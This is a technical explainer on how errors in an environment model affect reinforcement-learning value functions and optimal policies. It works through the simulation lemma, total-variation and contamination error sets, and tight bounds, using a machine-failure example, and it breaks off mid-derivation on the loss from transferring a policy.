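# How sensitive reinforcement-learning value functions are to errors in the environment model, and how the bounds are used to train robust policies

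## What does it mean for an environment model to be slightly wrong?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Engineers usually train the policy in a simulator, or compute it from transition probabilities estimated from past records, and then run it in a warehouse, a vehicle or a market that behaves a little differently. The theory of sensitivity to model error concerns how much reward the policy can lose because of that difference.

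A model can differ from the real environment because of modelling errors in the simulator, drift in the environment over time, unexpected perturbations or deliberate attacks (Wang and Zou, 2022, *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*). Planners also simplify models on purpose. In transport logistics, they often leave out unlikely events because they have no historical data on them, although such events can greatly affect the best attainable cost (Kern, Simroth and Zähle, 2019, *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*). Analysing these cases exactly requires a model of the decisions, a measure of how wrong the environment model is, and a choice of which loss to count.

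### Decisions, rewards and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a transition kernel P and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward with mean R(s,a), and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities P(·|s,a), which depend only on the current state and action. One can picture the kernel as a table with a row for each state-action pair, where each row is a probability distribution over next states.

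Rewards lie in [0,1] throughout. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so no policy can collect a discounted total of more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The lecture notes *MDP Basics* call this bound the effective horizon. For γ = 0.9 it is 10, and the first ten steps account for about 65% of the total weight.

All the calculations use the example of a machine that is either working or failed. While it works, its operator chooses at every step between fast mode, which earns 1, and slow mode, which earns 0.6. A failed machine earns 0 forever. In the nominal model, which the operator uses to plan, the machine never fails in either mode.

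The value function $V^\pi$ of a policy π gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted sum of rewards under that policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

With γ = 0.9, a working machine has a nominal value of 1/(1−0.9) = 10 if it always runs fast and 0.6/(1−0.9) = 6 if it always runs slow. A failed machine has value 0 whatever the operator does. The optimal value function $V^*$ gives the best attainable value at each state, which is 10 for a working machine and 0 for a failed one. In a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state attains the best value at every state. In the nominal model, that policy is to always run fast.

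A finer quantity is the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the value of taking action a once and following π afterwards. (Jamieson, in *CSE 542*, a university course on statistical reinforcement learning, defines both functions in the same way.) It satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

For the policy that always runs fast, a single slow step has an action value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. Running slow once lowers the value by 0.4, compared with 4 for running slow forever.

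### The Bellman operator and its contraction

The last formula is nearly a recipe for computing values. Take any guess V about what each state is worth, act once according to π, and credit V for whatever comes after. The Bellman operator $T^\pi$ performs this one-step update:

$$(T^\pi V)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The true value function of π is the only function that the update leaves unchanged. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the optimality operator T, whose fixed point is $V^*$.

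To see how guesses improve, measure the distance between two functions by the sup-norm, the largest absolute difference over all states, written $\|V - W\|_\infty$. Apply $T^\pi$ to two guesses V and W. The rewards cancel, and what remains at each state is γ times an average of the differences V(s′) − W(s′). An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it, so

$$\|T^\pi V - T^\pi W\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|V - W\|_\infty.$$

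The same holds for T, because two maxima over actions differ by no more than the largest difference at any single action. Such a map is called a γ-contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point and that repeated updates converge to it. For the working machine, each update multiplies the distance from the correct value by exactly γ = 0.9. Starting from a guess of 0, the optimality operator produces 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, so the distance from the correct value of 10 falls from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29.

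Contraction also limits the effect of model error. A wrong kernel or reward gives a wrong operator, which introduces a small error at every update. Each error shrinks by the factor γ at every later update, so the errors add up to at most 1/(1−γ) times the one-step error. To use this bound, we need to measure the one-step error.

### How far apart are two rows?

Suppose a nominal model predicts that a parcel will arrive on time with probability 0.90, arrive early with probability 0.10 and get lost with probability 0. In the true environment, these probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, 0 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The total variation (TV) distance is half of that, 0.05. It is the amount of probability that has to move, here from "early" to "lost", to turn the first distribution into the second. It is also the largest difference between the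 probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. A transition kernel has one distribution for each state-action pair, and the distance between two kernels is the largest distance over all pairs.

The effect of moving probability between outcomes depends on their values, and it is limited by the span of the value function, its largest value minus its smallest. Suppose the on-time state is worth 6, the early state 8 and the lost state 1, so the span is 7. The expected value is 6.2 in the nominal model and 5.85 in the true environment, a difference of 0.35, or 0.05 × 7. This is the largest drop that moving 5% of the probability can cause, because the move is from the best outcome to the worst. Adding 100 to every value would raise the sup-norm from 8 to 108 but leave the span and the difference in expected value unchanged.

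Some papers measure model error by the L1 distance between distributions, and others by half that distance, called total variation (TV). This report uses TV, as do *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) and the statistics paper *A General Decision Theory for Huber's $\epsilon$-Contamination Model* (2015). The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* measure the error of an estimated kernel in L1. An appendix to *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025) defines TV with the factor ½ but then describes an L1-norm constraint as total variation. An L1 radius of 0.10 allows the same perturbations as a TV radius of 0.05, so comparing two bounds, or copying a radius from one paper into another's algorithm, requires checking the convention first.

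### Contamination

Misspecification can take any form. A particularly simple one replaces the nominal kernel P by

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,$$

where Q is another kernel, often unknown. One can read this as a coin toss at every step: with probability 1−ε the next state follows the nominal rule, and with probability ε it follows Q. Kern and colleagues use the form to add an unlikely event to a simplified model. A transition from x to y that was impossible before now gets the small probability ε, and the corresponding row of Q puts all its weight on y. They point out that Q can equally stand for an occasional departure from the normal rules.

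The machine's true environment has this form. The machine now fails with probability ε per step in fast mode, but still never fails in slow mode. It collects the current step's reward before any failure takes effect. In Q, the row for fast mode puts probability 1 on the failed state, and every other row is the same as in P.

An ε-contamination moves each row by at most ε in TV distance. If p, p′ and q are corresponding rows of P, P′ and Q, then p′ − p = ε(q − p), so the TV distance between p′ and p is ε times the TV distance between q and p. The bound follows because TV distance is at most 1. The L1 distance between p′ and p is at most 2ε. The machine's fast row reaches both limits because p and q put all their probability on different states, "working" and "failed".

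The converse fails, since a distribution within TV distance ε of p need not be an ε-contamination of p. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, state that p′ is an ε-contamination of p exactly when p′(x) ≥ (1−ε)p(x) for every outcome x. (If we solve the mixture for q, its entries always sum to 1, so q is a valid distribution as long as none of them is negative.) In the parcel example, the true row lies within TV distance 0.05 of the nominal one. But a 0.05-contamination would have to keep at least 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 of probability on "early", and the true row has only 0.05 there. The smallest ε that passes the test is 0.5, ten times the TV distance. If early deliveries stopped altogether and the lost share rose to 0.10, the TV distance would be 0.10, but the smallest ε that passes would be 1.

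Contamination can add any outcome but can remove only a small fraction of each existing outcome's probability. A TV ball, the set of all distributions within a given TV distance, allows probability to be both added and deleted, as *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explain. Contamination therefore fits an environment in which a rare new accident appears, but fits poorly when a helpful event becomes rarer.

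*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the TV neighbourhood as strictly larger, which is true in general but not for every row. The two sets are the same when the nominal row puts all its probability on one state, as both rows of the working machine do, because any row within TV distance ε keeps at least 1−ε on that state, which is all the test requires. The difference between the two descriptions therefore appears in the parcel example but not in the machine example.

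The distinction between TV perturbations and contamination matters because, as the parcel example shows, the TV ball does not fit inside a contamination set of twice the size. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that telling two hypotheses apart under TV perturbations of size ε takes, up to a constant factor, no more samples than under contamination of size 2ε, but their result concerns only sample sizes in testing.

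The formula comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when their assumptions hold only approximately. In 1964 Peter Huber considered measurements of which a fraction 1−ε follow a normal distribution and the rest follow an unknown one. A few gross errors can badly distort the average of such data, and Huber looked for estimators that would be less sensitive to them. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that work with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid. Vallinayagam and colleagues trace the use of both the contamination set and the TV set as neighbourhoods for hypothesis testing to a paper Huber published in 1965.

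Reinforcement learning adopted Huber's formula for contaminated samples but uses it to describe contamination in the environment where the policy runs. The training data may be perfectly clean. Wang and Zou treat learning from corrupted data as a fundamentally different problem.

Their own work uses contamination to define an uncertainty set, a collection of kernels to protect a policy against, by letting Q range over all possible kernels. They write R for ε, which is easy to confuse with the reward. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) uses ρ for both the contamination level and the radius of a TV set. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adopts the contamination model, and warns that ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values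 from experience, can produce a policy that does much worse in the true environment.

### Three different losses

We can measure the effect of the error in at least three ways. Let P be the nominal kernel, P′ the true one, and $\hat\pi$ a policy that is optimal under P.

- The change in one policy's value, $V^{\pi}_{P'} - V^{\pi}_{P}$, compares the same policy in two environments.
- The change in the optimal value, $V^*_{P'} - V^*_{P}$, compares the best that anyone could do in each environment, usually with different policies.
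- The transfer loss, $V^*_{P'} - V^{\hat\pi}_{P'}$, compares two policies in the true environment: the best one there, and the one that was best in the model.

Kern and colleagues distinguish the first two by whether the planner re-optimises after the change or keeps the old policy. *Approximate Planning* separates the first from the third, because an error in evaluating a policy does not always lead to an error in choosing one. The first two can be positive or negative, since a model can underestimate value as well as overestimate it, but the third, the transfer loss, is never negative.

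For the policy that is actually transferred, a simple identity connects them. Its shortfall against the value that the model promised equals the fall in the optimal value plus the transfer loss:

$$V^*_{P} - V^{\hat\pi}_{P'} = \big(V^*_{P} - V^*_{P'}\big) + \big(V^*_{P'} - V^{\hat\pi}_{P'}\big).$$

At the unrealistic extreme of ε = 1, fast mode earns 1 and then fails immediately, so the operator who expected 10 gets 1, a shortfall of 9. Slow mode is still worth 6, so 4 of that shortfall comes from the optimal value falling from 10 to 6. The other 5 is transfer loss. A better model could have saved only those 5, because planning can't make fast mode safe.

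When failures are rare, any positive ε lowers the value of running fast below 10. As long as that value stays above 6, fast mode is still the right choice and the transfer loss is 0.

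## How far can the value of a fixed policy move?

Suppose the operator always runs the machine in fast mode, so that only the environment differs from the plan. We can work out the new value by hand for this one machine. For a large MDP whose true kernel we don't know exactly, we need a general way to convert one-step errors in the model into an error in value.

### An exact identity

Fixing the policy π removes the choice of actions from the problem. Averaging the kernel's rows over the actions that π picks leaves a matrix $P^\pi$ with one row of next-state probabilities for each state. The matrix $P'^\pi$ does the same for the true environment. Assume for now that both environments pay the same rewards $r^\pi$, and write V and V′ for the value of π in the nominal model and in the true environment. Each satisfies its own Bellman equation:

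$$V = r^\pi + \gamma P^\pi V, \qquad V' = r^\pi + \gamma P'^\pi V'.$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the rewards. Adding and subtracting $\gamma P'^\pi V$ then gives

$$V - V' = \gamma (P^\pi - P'^\pi) V + \gamma P'^\pi (V - V').$$

The gap V − V′ now stands on both sides, and solving for it yields the identity

$$V - V' = \gamma\,(I - \gamma P'^\pi)^{-1}(P^\pi - P'^\pi)\,V.$$

The inverse equals the sum $I + \gamma P'^\pi + \gamma^2 (P'^\pi)^2 + \dots$, and the t-th power of $P'^\pi$ gives the probability of being in each state after t steps. Row s of the inverse therefore gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state when the policy starts from s in the true environment. Each row sums to 1/(1−γ). The other factor, $\gamma(P^\pi - P'^\pi)V$, is the one-step error, the amount by which the nominal model overestimates the discounted value of the next state. So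 the change in value is the sum of the one-step errors, each weighted by the discounted visits to the state where it occurs.

If the machine fails with probability ε = 0.05 per step in fast mode and γ = 0.9, the next state's value is 10 under the nominal model, but the true expectation is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The one-step error is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A working machine makes 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.90 discounted visits to the working state before it fails. Multiplying the one-step error by the discounted visits gives 3.10, so the value of always running fast falls from 10 to 6.90.

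The identity also holds if we count visits in the nominal model and measure the one-step error with V′. The nominal machine makes 10 discounted visits to the working state, and each visit lowers the value by 0.9 × 0.05 × 6.90 ≈ 0.31, which again gives 3.10. The visits and the values have to come from different environments. Taking both from the nominal model gives 10 × 0.45 = 4.5, which overstates the change.

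Jamieson states the identity for action values and calls the equality the simulation lemma, although many papers use that name only for an inequality that follows from it. The notes *Approximate Planning* derive the same result by unrolling the recursion one step at a time, and average it over the starting states. If the rewards also differ, their difference $r^\pi - r'^\pi$ is added to the one-step error and weighted in the same way.

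An error in one row of the model's transition kernel doesn't change the policy's value if the policy never uses that row, or if the error only moves probability between equally valuable states. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. But using these facts requires knowing the true kernel, and usually we know only a limit on how wrong the model can be.

### The simulation lemma

The inequality goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), whose *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives algorithms that learn near-optimal behaviour with a polynomial amount of computation and experience. Such an algorithm estimates a model from observed transitions and must determine when values computed in that model are accurate enough to act on.

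The original lemma bounded the error in each transition probability. Later work bounded the error in a whole row of the transition matrix, as Lobel and Parr (2024) recount in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The change matters in large problems because small errors in many entries can add up to a large error in the row.

Suppose that every row of the nominal kernel lies within TV distance δ of the true row, and every expected reward within ε_r of the true one. Averaging over actions can't increase these distances, so the same limits apply to $P^\pi$ and $r^\pi$ for any policy. Let e be the largest gap between V and V′ over all states. The recursion behind the identity splits the gap at any state into a reward error, a transition error and a leftover gap at the next state:

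- The reward error is at most ε_r.
- The transition error is at most γδ times the span of V, and the span is at most 1/(1−γ) because all rewards lie in [0,1].
- The leftover is γ times an average of gaps, so it is at most γe.

Hence e ≤ ε_r + γδ/(1−γ) + γe, and solving for e gives the simulation lemma:

$$\|V - V'\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

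The reward term has one factor of 1/(1−γ) because a reward error can recur at every step and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1−γ). Transition errors can recur just as often, which explains one of the two factors in the second term. The other factor is the most value a single transition error can remove, which happens when it moves probability from a state with value 1/(1−γ) to a state with value 0, where the process then stays. The numerator contains γ because a wrong transition first affects the reward one step later. At γ = 0.9, the lemma multiplies a reward error by 10 and a transition error by 90. At γ = 0.99, the multipliers are 100 and 9,900.

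*Approximate Planning* gives a looser bound than the lemma above because it multiplies the L1 distance by the sup-norm of V, rather than the TV distance by the span, and drops the factor γ. For the machine at γ = 0.9, its bound on the loss is 10 × 10 × 0.10 = 10, the machine's entire nominal value. The lemma gives 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, and the true loss is 3.10.

### Why the lemma overcounts

The figure of 4.5 appeared earlier as the product of the nominal visits and the nominal one-step error. The lemma's bound includes 0.45 for each of 10 discounted steps, but the machine is still working in only 6.90 of them. In the rest it has already failed, so no more value can be lost.

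Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the recursion, which treats the model as if it could misplace another δ of the probability at every step. If both environments start in the same state, the usual argument adds at most δ per step to the TV distance between their state distributions, so the distance after t steps is at most tδ. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 at step 20 and 2 at step 40, although TV distance cannot exceed 1.

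This linear drift leads straight back to the lemma. With equal rewards in [0,1], the expected reward at step t can differ between the environments by at most the TV distance between the two state distributions. Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, t\,\delta = \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is exactly the lemma's transition term. The impossible distances after step 20 do limited harm at γ = 0.9, where the steps from 20 onwards carry only 12% of the total discounted weight. At γ = 0.99 they carry 82%.

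### The overlap argument

Lobel and Parr track how much the two distributions still overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus the TV distance. For the parcel rows (0.90, 0.10, 0) and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the overlap is 0.90 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.95.

Let $\mu_t$ and $\mu'_t$ be the distributions over states after $t$ steps in the two environments. The distributions share probability $m_t(s) = \min\{\mu_t(s), \mu'_t(s)\}$ at each state $s$, and their total overlap is $M_t = \sum_s m_t(s)$. Both processes start in the same state, so $M_0 = 1$.

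Now let both environments take one more step, and look only at the shared probability at s. The nominal model sends a fraction $P^\pi(x|s)$ of it to state x, and the true environment sends a fraction $P'^\pi(x|s)$. Whichever fraction is smaller arrives at x in both cases. Adding up these common arrivals over all s and x gives

$$M_{t+1} \;\ge\; \sum_s m_t(s)\sum_x \min\{P^\pi(x|s),\,P'^\pi(x|s)\} \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,M_t.$$

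The second inequality holds because the inner sum is the overlap of two rows, which is at least 1−δ. (The published proof has a maximum over states at this point where the argument needs a minimum, but the result stands.) Repeating the step gives

$$M_t \ge (1-\delta)^t.$$

Each step can now remove at most a fraction δ of the remaining overlap between the two processes. With δ = 0.05, the overlap is at least 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40, so the TV distance is at most 0.64 and 0.87, respectively. This calculation leaves out any probability that separates and later comes back together, which could only increase the overlap.

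To get a bound on value, suppose that V is the larger of the two values; the other case is symmetric. At step t, the shared probability $M_t$ sits on the same states in both environments, so the rewards it earns differ by at most ε_r. The remaining 1 − $M_t$ earns at most 1 in the nominal model and at least 0 in the true environment. The difference in expected reward is therefore at most

$$(1 - M_t) + \varepsilon_r M_t = 1 - (1-\varepsilon_r)M_t \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon_r)(1-\delta)^t.$$

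Multiplying by γ^t and summing over all steps gives two geometric series, and hence the theorem of Lobel and Parr:

$$\|V - V'\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

Unlike the older lemma, this bound never exceeds 1/(1−γ), the largest value that any policy can have.

### The environments that attain it

Lobel and Parr construct two MDPs whose values differ by exactly their bound, which proves that the bound can't be improved. The first MDP has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, and each state leads only to itself. In the second, the good state has reward 1−ε_r and leads to the bad state with probability δ. The value of the good state is 1/(1−γ) in the first MDP and (1−ε_r)/(1−γ(1−δ)) in the second.

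With ε_r = 0, the new bound equals the machine's loss of 3.10 in fast mode, so this is the largest loss that a TV error of 0.05 can cause at γ = 0.9. If fast mode also earned 0.9 instead of the 1 assumed in the plan, the machine's value would fall further, to 0.9/0.145 ≈ 6.21. The loss would then be 3.79, which again equals the new bound, while the older lemma gives 1 + 4.5 = 5.5.

The example also shows why a transition error acts like a lower discount factor. Discounting by γ has the same effect on expected reward as ending the process with probability 1−γ after each step. Adding a failure probability δ lowers the chance of continuing from γ to γ(1−δ). A machine that fails 5% of the time at γ = 0.9 is therefore worth exactly as much as a machine that never fails at γ = 0.855. At γ = 0.99, the same failure rate lowers the combined factor to 0.9405 and shortens the effective horizon from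 100 steps to 16.8. Raising γ further hardly lengthens the horizon, because the machine lasts only 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average.

The two bounds agree for small errors. At ε_r = δ = 0, the derivative of the new bound is 1/(1−γ) with respect to ε_r and γ/(1−γ)² with respect to δ. These are the coefficients in the simulation lemma, so the lemma is the linear approximation of the new bound at that point. Lobel and Parr conclude that no linear bound can do better as the errors approach zero. The new bound rises more slowly as δ grows, so the lemma's bound lies above it.

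Let x = γδ/(1−γ). With equal rewards, the linear bound is x and the tight bound is x/(1+x), both as shares of the largest possible value, so the linear bound is 1+x times the tight bound. The table compares both with the machine's exact value.

| γ | Failure probability | Nominal value | True value | Exact loss (= tight bound) | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 10 | 9.91 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
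| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 6.90 | 3.10 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 90.99 | 9.01 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 100 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 495 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500.3 | 499.7 | 999 |

At γ = 0.99 and a failure probability of 0.05, the linear bound is almost five times the machine's nominal value. The bound becomes useless once x reaches 1, which takes a TV error of 0.11 at γ = 0.9, only 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and just one failure in a thousand steps in the last row. The tight bound is still informative in that row, and it implies that a model with 99.9% accuracy at each step can overstate a policy's value by a factor of two.

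### A fixed number of steps

Many tasks end after a set number of steps H and don't discount. The same proof works if the sums stop at H, and the policy may even change from step to step. Lobel and Parr obtain

$$|V - V'| \;\le\; H - (1-\varepsilon_r)\,\frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}$$

for the value at the start, where the older recursion gives $\varepsilon_r H + \delta H(H-1)/2$. The second horizon factor of the discounted case has become the sum 0 + 1 + … + (H−1), because an error at one step can spoil every reward after it. For the machine with δ = 0.05 and H = 10, the exact loss is 1.97 and the linear bound is 2.25. Over 100 steps the loss is 80.1 and the linear bound is 247.5, more than the 100 that a perfect machine would earn.

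Lobel and Parr also apply the overlap argument to options, which are actions that run for several steps, such as "walk to the door". Work on options still uses an error condition that limits each transition entry separately. With 11 states, γ = 0.9, equal rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.01 per entry, the previous bound gives 11, which is above the maximum value of 10, and Lobel and Parr's bound gives 5.

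### What "tight" means here

The bound is the tightest possible given only γ, δ and ε_r, because for at least one pair of MDPs with those parameters, the policy's two values differ by the full bound. For most pairs they differ by less, sometimes far less.

For the machine, the TV distance between the two kernels is 0.05 because the fast-mode row is off by that much, so the bound for an arbitrary policy at γ = 0.9 is 3.10. The policy that always runs slow never uses the wrong row, so its loss is 0.

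In a variant of this example, a failed machine is repaired with probability 0.5 per step in both environments. The TV error is still 0.05, but a failed machine is now worth 8.18 in the nominal model, so a failure lowers the value by 1.82 instead of 10. The true value of always running fast is 9.24, a loss of 0.76. The tight bound is still 3.10 because it has no term for repair. Knowing the actual span of V can help more than having the best possible constants. With that span in place of its upper limit 1/(1−γ), the older recursion gives a bound of 0.9 × 0.05 × 1.82 × 10 ≈ 0.82.

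The linear lemma is also loose when the model is learned from samples. *Approximate Planning* combines it with the number of samples needed to estimate every row to a given L1 accuracy. The total needed for a near-optimal policy then grows with 1/(1−γ)⁴ and with the square of the number of states. In the best known analysis, according to the notes, the total grows only with 1/(1−γ)³ and in proportion to the number of states. The overlap argument can't close this gap, because with enough samples the errors are small and its bound is nearly the same as the linear one. The extra samples come from requiring every row to be accurate. The identity contains only the error in the expected value of the next state, and random estimation errors in a row's entries largely cancel in that average.

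### How papers of 2026 use the lemma

Recent work mostly keeps the linear form. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use it to decide when an algorithm has seen enough data. Two players choose actions at the same time, and the algorithm looks for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain much by deviating alone. After each round of sampling, it computes half of R_max·H² times the largest L1 error still consistent with the data, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Sampling stops when this bound falls to a quarter of the target accuracy.

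The linear form is only slightly looser here because the rule stops only when the errors are tiny. At the default settings of the scaling experiments (H = 3, target accuracy 0.2), the overlap argument would tighten the bound by less than 1%. Rounding H(H−1) up to H² matters more, because it raises the bound by half at H = 3. Since the bound grows with H² and the L1 error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, the samples required for a given accuracy grow with H⁴, so doubling the horizon multiplies them by 16.

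The guarantee is also conservative in practice. With a target accuracy of 0.1, the strategies that He and Parker report matched the exact solver's value in the true game wherever an exact equilibrium existed. The algorithm's own value estimates were off by at most about 0.003. Even at the looser target of 0.2, four small games required between 6 and 43 million sampled trajectories.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, use the lemma to argue against simulation. They study software agents that write many candidate machine-learning programs and must choose which to keep, when a single run can take hours. One way to save time is to have a language model predict how each run would unfold. If a run has H stages and the predictor has a TV error of at most δ at each stage, the predicted final score is off by at most min{1, Hδ}, plus any error in judging the predicted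 result. The bound has only one factor of H because the reward comes once, at the end. The cap at 1 rules out impossible values, but the overlap argument would give a tighter bound. With 20 stages and δ = 0.05, the capped bound is 1, while 1 − 0.95²⁰ is 0.64.

Lee and colleagues train a model to pick the better program directly. On 12,438 held-out pairs it was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. These measured accuracies are stronger evidence than the lemma. An upper bound that grows with H doesn't show that the actual error grows, and the theorem is about predicted scores, whereas the trained model predicts which program wins.

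In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make a third use of the lemma, as a starting point for learning simulators whose errors a policy can't exploit. They state the linear bound with the worst TV error over all state-action pairs, and warn that training a simulator against local errors in this way can be overly conservative, because it spends effort on pairs that no relevant policy visits.

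Their alternative averages the TV error over a data distribution. It requires a coverage constant κ such that, for every policy of interest, the expected discounted number of visits to any state-action pair is at most κ times that pair's probability under the data distribution. With rewards in [0,1], and apart from approximation errors in training, the change in value is then at most γκ/(1−γ) times the average TV error. The other horizon factor is now in κ, which is at least 1/(1−γ) because the discounted visits sum to 1/(1−γ) over all pairs and the probabilities sum to 1.

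The averaging can still remove all of the overcounting. If the data follow the same proportions as the fast policy's own visits in the true environment, κ is 10 for the machine at γ = 0.9. Then 69% of the data comes from the working state, so the average TV error is about 0.0345 and the bound is 0.9 × 10 × 10 × 0.0345 ≈ 3.10, which matches the exact loss. If the data rarely cover what the policy does, κ becomes large and the bound is too loose to be of much use. Dann and colleagues therefore let the algorithm collect new data where the simulator's errors are largest. In tests on five simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training on a fixed, biased data set. On one task, a pendulum, the average error over all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

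## How far can the optimal value move, and what does a transferred policy lose?

An operator who learns that fast mode breaks the machine can switch to slow mode, so at γ = 0.9 the optimal value never falls below 6. An operator who doesn't learn of the failures keeps running fast, and the transfer loss is the difference between the values the two operators obtain.

### From one policy to the best policy

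The optimal value at a state is the maximum, over all policies, of the value there. Two maxima over the same set never differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. Suppose f has the larger maximum and attains it at π. Since g(π) can't exceed max g, the difference max f − max g is at most f(π) − g(π). Applying this to the values of each policy under the two kernels gives

$$|V^*_{P}(s) - V^*_{P'}(s)| \;\le\; \max_\pi |V^\pi_{P}(s) - V^\pi_{P'}(s)|.$$

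So any bound that holds for every fixed policy, such as the simulation lemma or Lobel and Parr's tight bound, also holds for the optimal value. Lobel and Parr's bound remains tight for the optimal value because the two MDPs that attain it have only one action in each state.

With a failure probability of 0.05 and γ = 0.9, fast mode is still the best choice, so the machine's optimal value falls by the full 3.10 that the tight bound allows. With a failure probability of 0.1, the bound allows a fall of 4.74, but the optimal value falls by only 4 because the operator can switch to slow mode.

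Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, trace results of this kind to Ward Whitt's 1978 work on planning with simplified models, and note that other researchers have since rederived parts of it several times. A version from 1998 multiplied the largest error in any single transition probability by the number of states. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, replaced that product with the largest L1 error in any row of the transition matrix. If one row puts all its probability on the wrong state in a problem with 1,000 states, the product is 1,000 and the L1 error is 2. Their bound combines the L1 distance with the sup-norm, like the bound in *Approximate Planning*, so it is still twice the transition term of the simulation lemma.

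Csáji and Monostori also bound the effect of changing the discount factor from γ₁ to γ₂. With rewards in [0,1], the optimal value changes by at most

$$\frac{|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|}{(1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2)}.$$

The nominal machine reaches this limit. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises its value from 10 to 100, an increase of 90, which is exactly what the formula gives. No fixed multiple of |γ₁ − γ₂| can bound the change, because the denominator approaches 0 as either discount factor approaches 1.

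Csáji and Monostori ran SARSA, a method that learns action values from experience, in 1,000 random grid worlds for each setting while the environment varied. SARSA tolerated even large changes in the costs, but large changes in the transition probabilities sharply reduced its performance. That fits the extra horizon factor on transition errors, although Csáji and Monostori suggest instead that the agent loses control when it can no longer predict the effects of its actions.

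### Why a small span makes a problem insensitive

We can get a more informative bound by keeping the actual span of the optimal value function. Let T and T′ be the optimality operators of the nominal model and the true environment, and assume equal rewards. Each optimal value function is the fixed point of its own operator, so the triangle inequality gives

$$\|V^*_P - V^*_{P'}\|_\infty \le \|TV^*_P - T'V^*_P\|_\infty + \|T'V^*_P - T'V^*_{P'}\|_\infty.$$

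The last term is at most γ times the left-hand side, by contraction. The term before it compares two maxima over actions, so it is at most the largest error at any single action, which is at most γδ·span($V^*_P$). Rearranging gives

$$\|V^*_P - V^*_{P'}\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\mathrm{span}(V^*_P)}{1-\gamma}.$$

A reward error of at most ε_r adds ε_r/(1−γ) to the bound. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) prove a general form of this bound and show that either of the two optimal value functions can be used on the right-hand side. The nominal one is usually more practical because the planner has already computed it.

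The span measures how much it matters which state the process is in. If some policy can reach the best state from every other state within D steps on average, the span is at most D, because the process loses at most one unit of reward per step on the way. A wrong transition then reduces the value by at most D, instead of by up to 1/(1−γ), so the sensitivity to transition errors has one factor of 1/(1−γ) instead of two.

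Suppose γ = 0.99 and a failed machine returns to work with probability 0.1 per step, so a repair takes 10 steps on average. In the nominal model, a working machine has value 100 and a failed one 90.8, a span of 9.2. If the failure probability is 0.05, the span bound allows the optimal value to fall by up to 45.4, and it actually falls by 31.2. Of the bounds that don't use the span, the tight bound allows a fall of up to 83.2 and the simulation lemma up to 495.

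### The transfer loss and its factor of two

Write B for the span bound above, and let $\hat\pi$ be optimal in the nominal model. Three steps bound its transfer loss:

1. The optimal value in the true environment is at most B above the nominal optimal value: $V^*_{P'} \le V^*_P + B$.
2. In the nominal model, $\hat\pi$ earns exactly the optimal value: $V^*_P = V^{\hat\pi}_P$.
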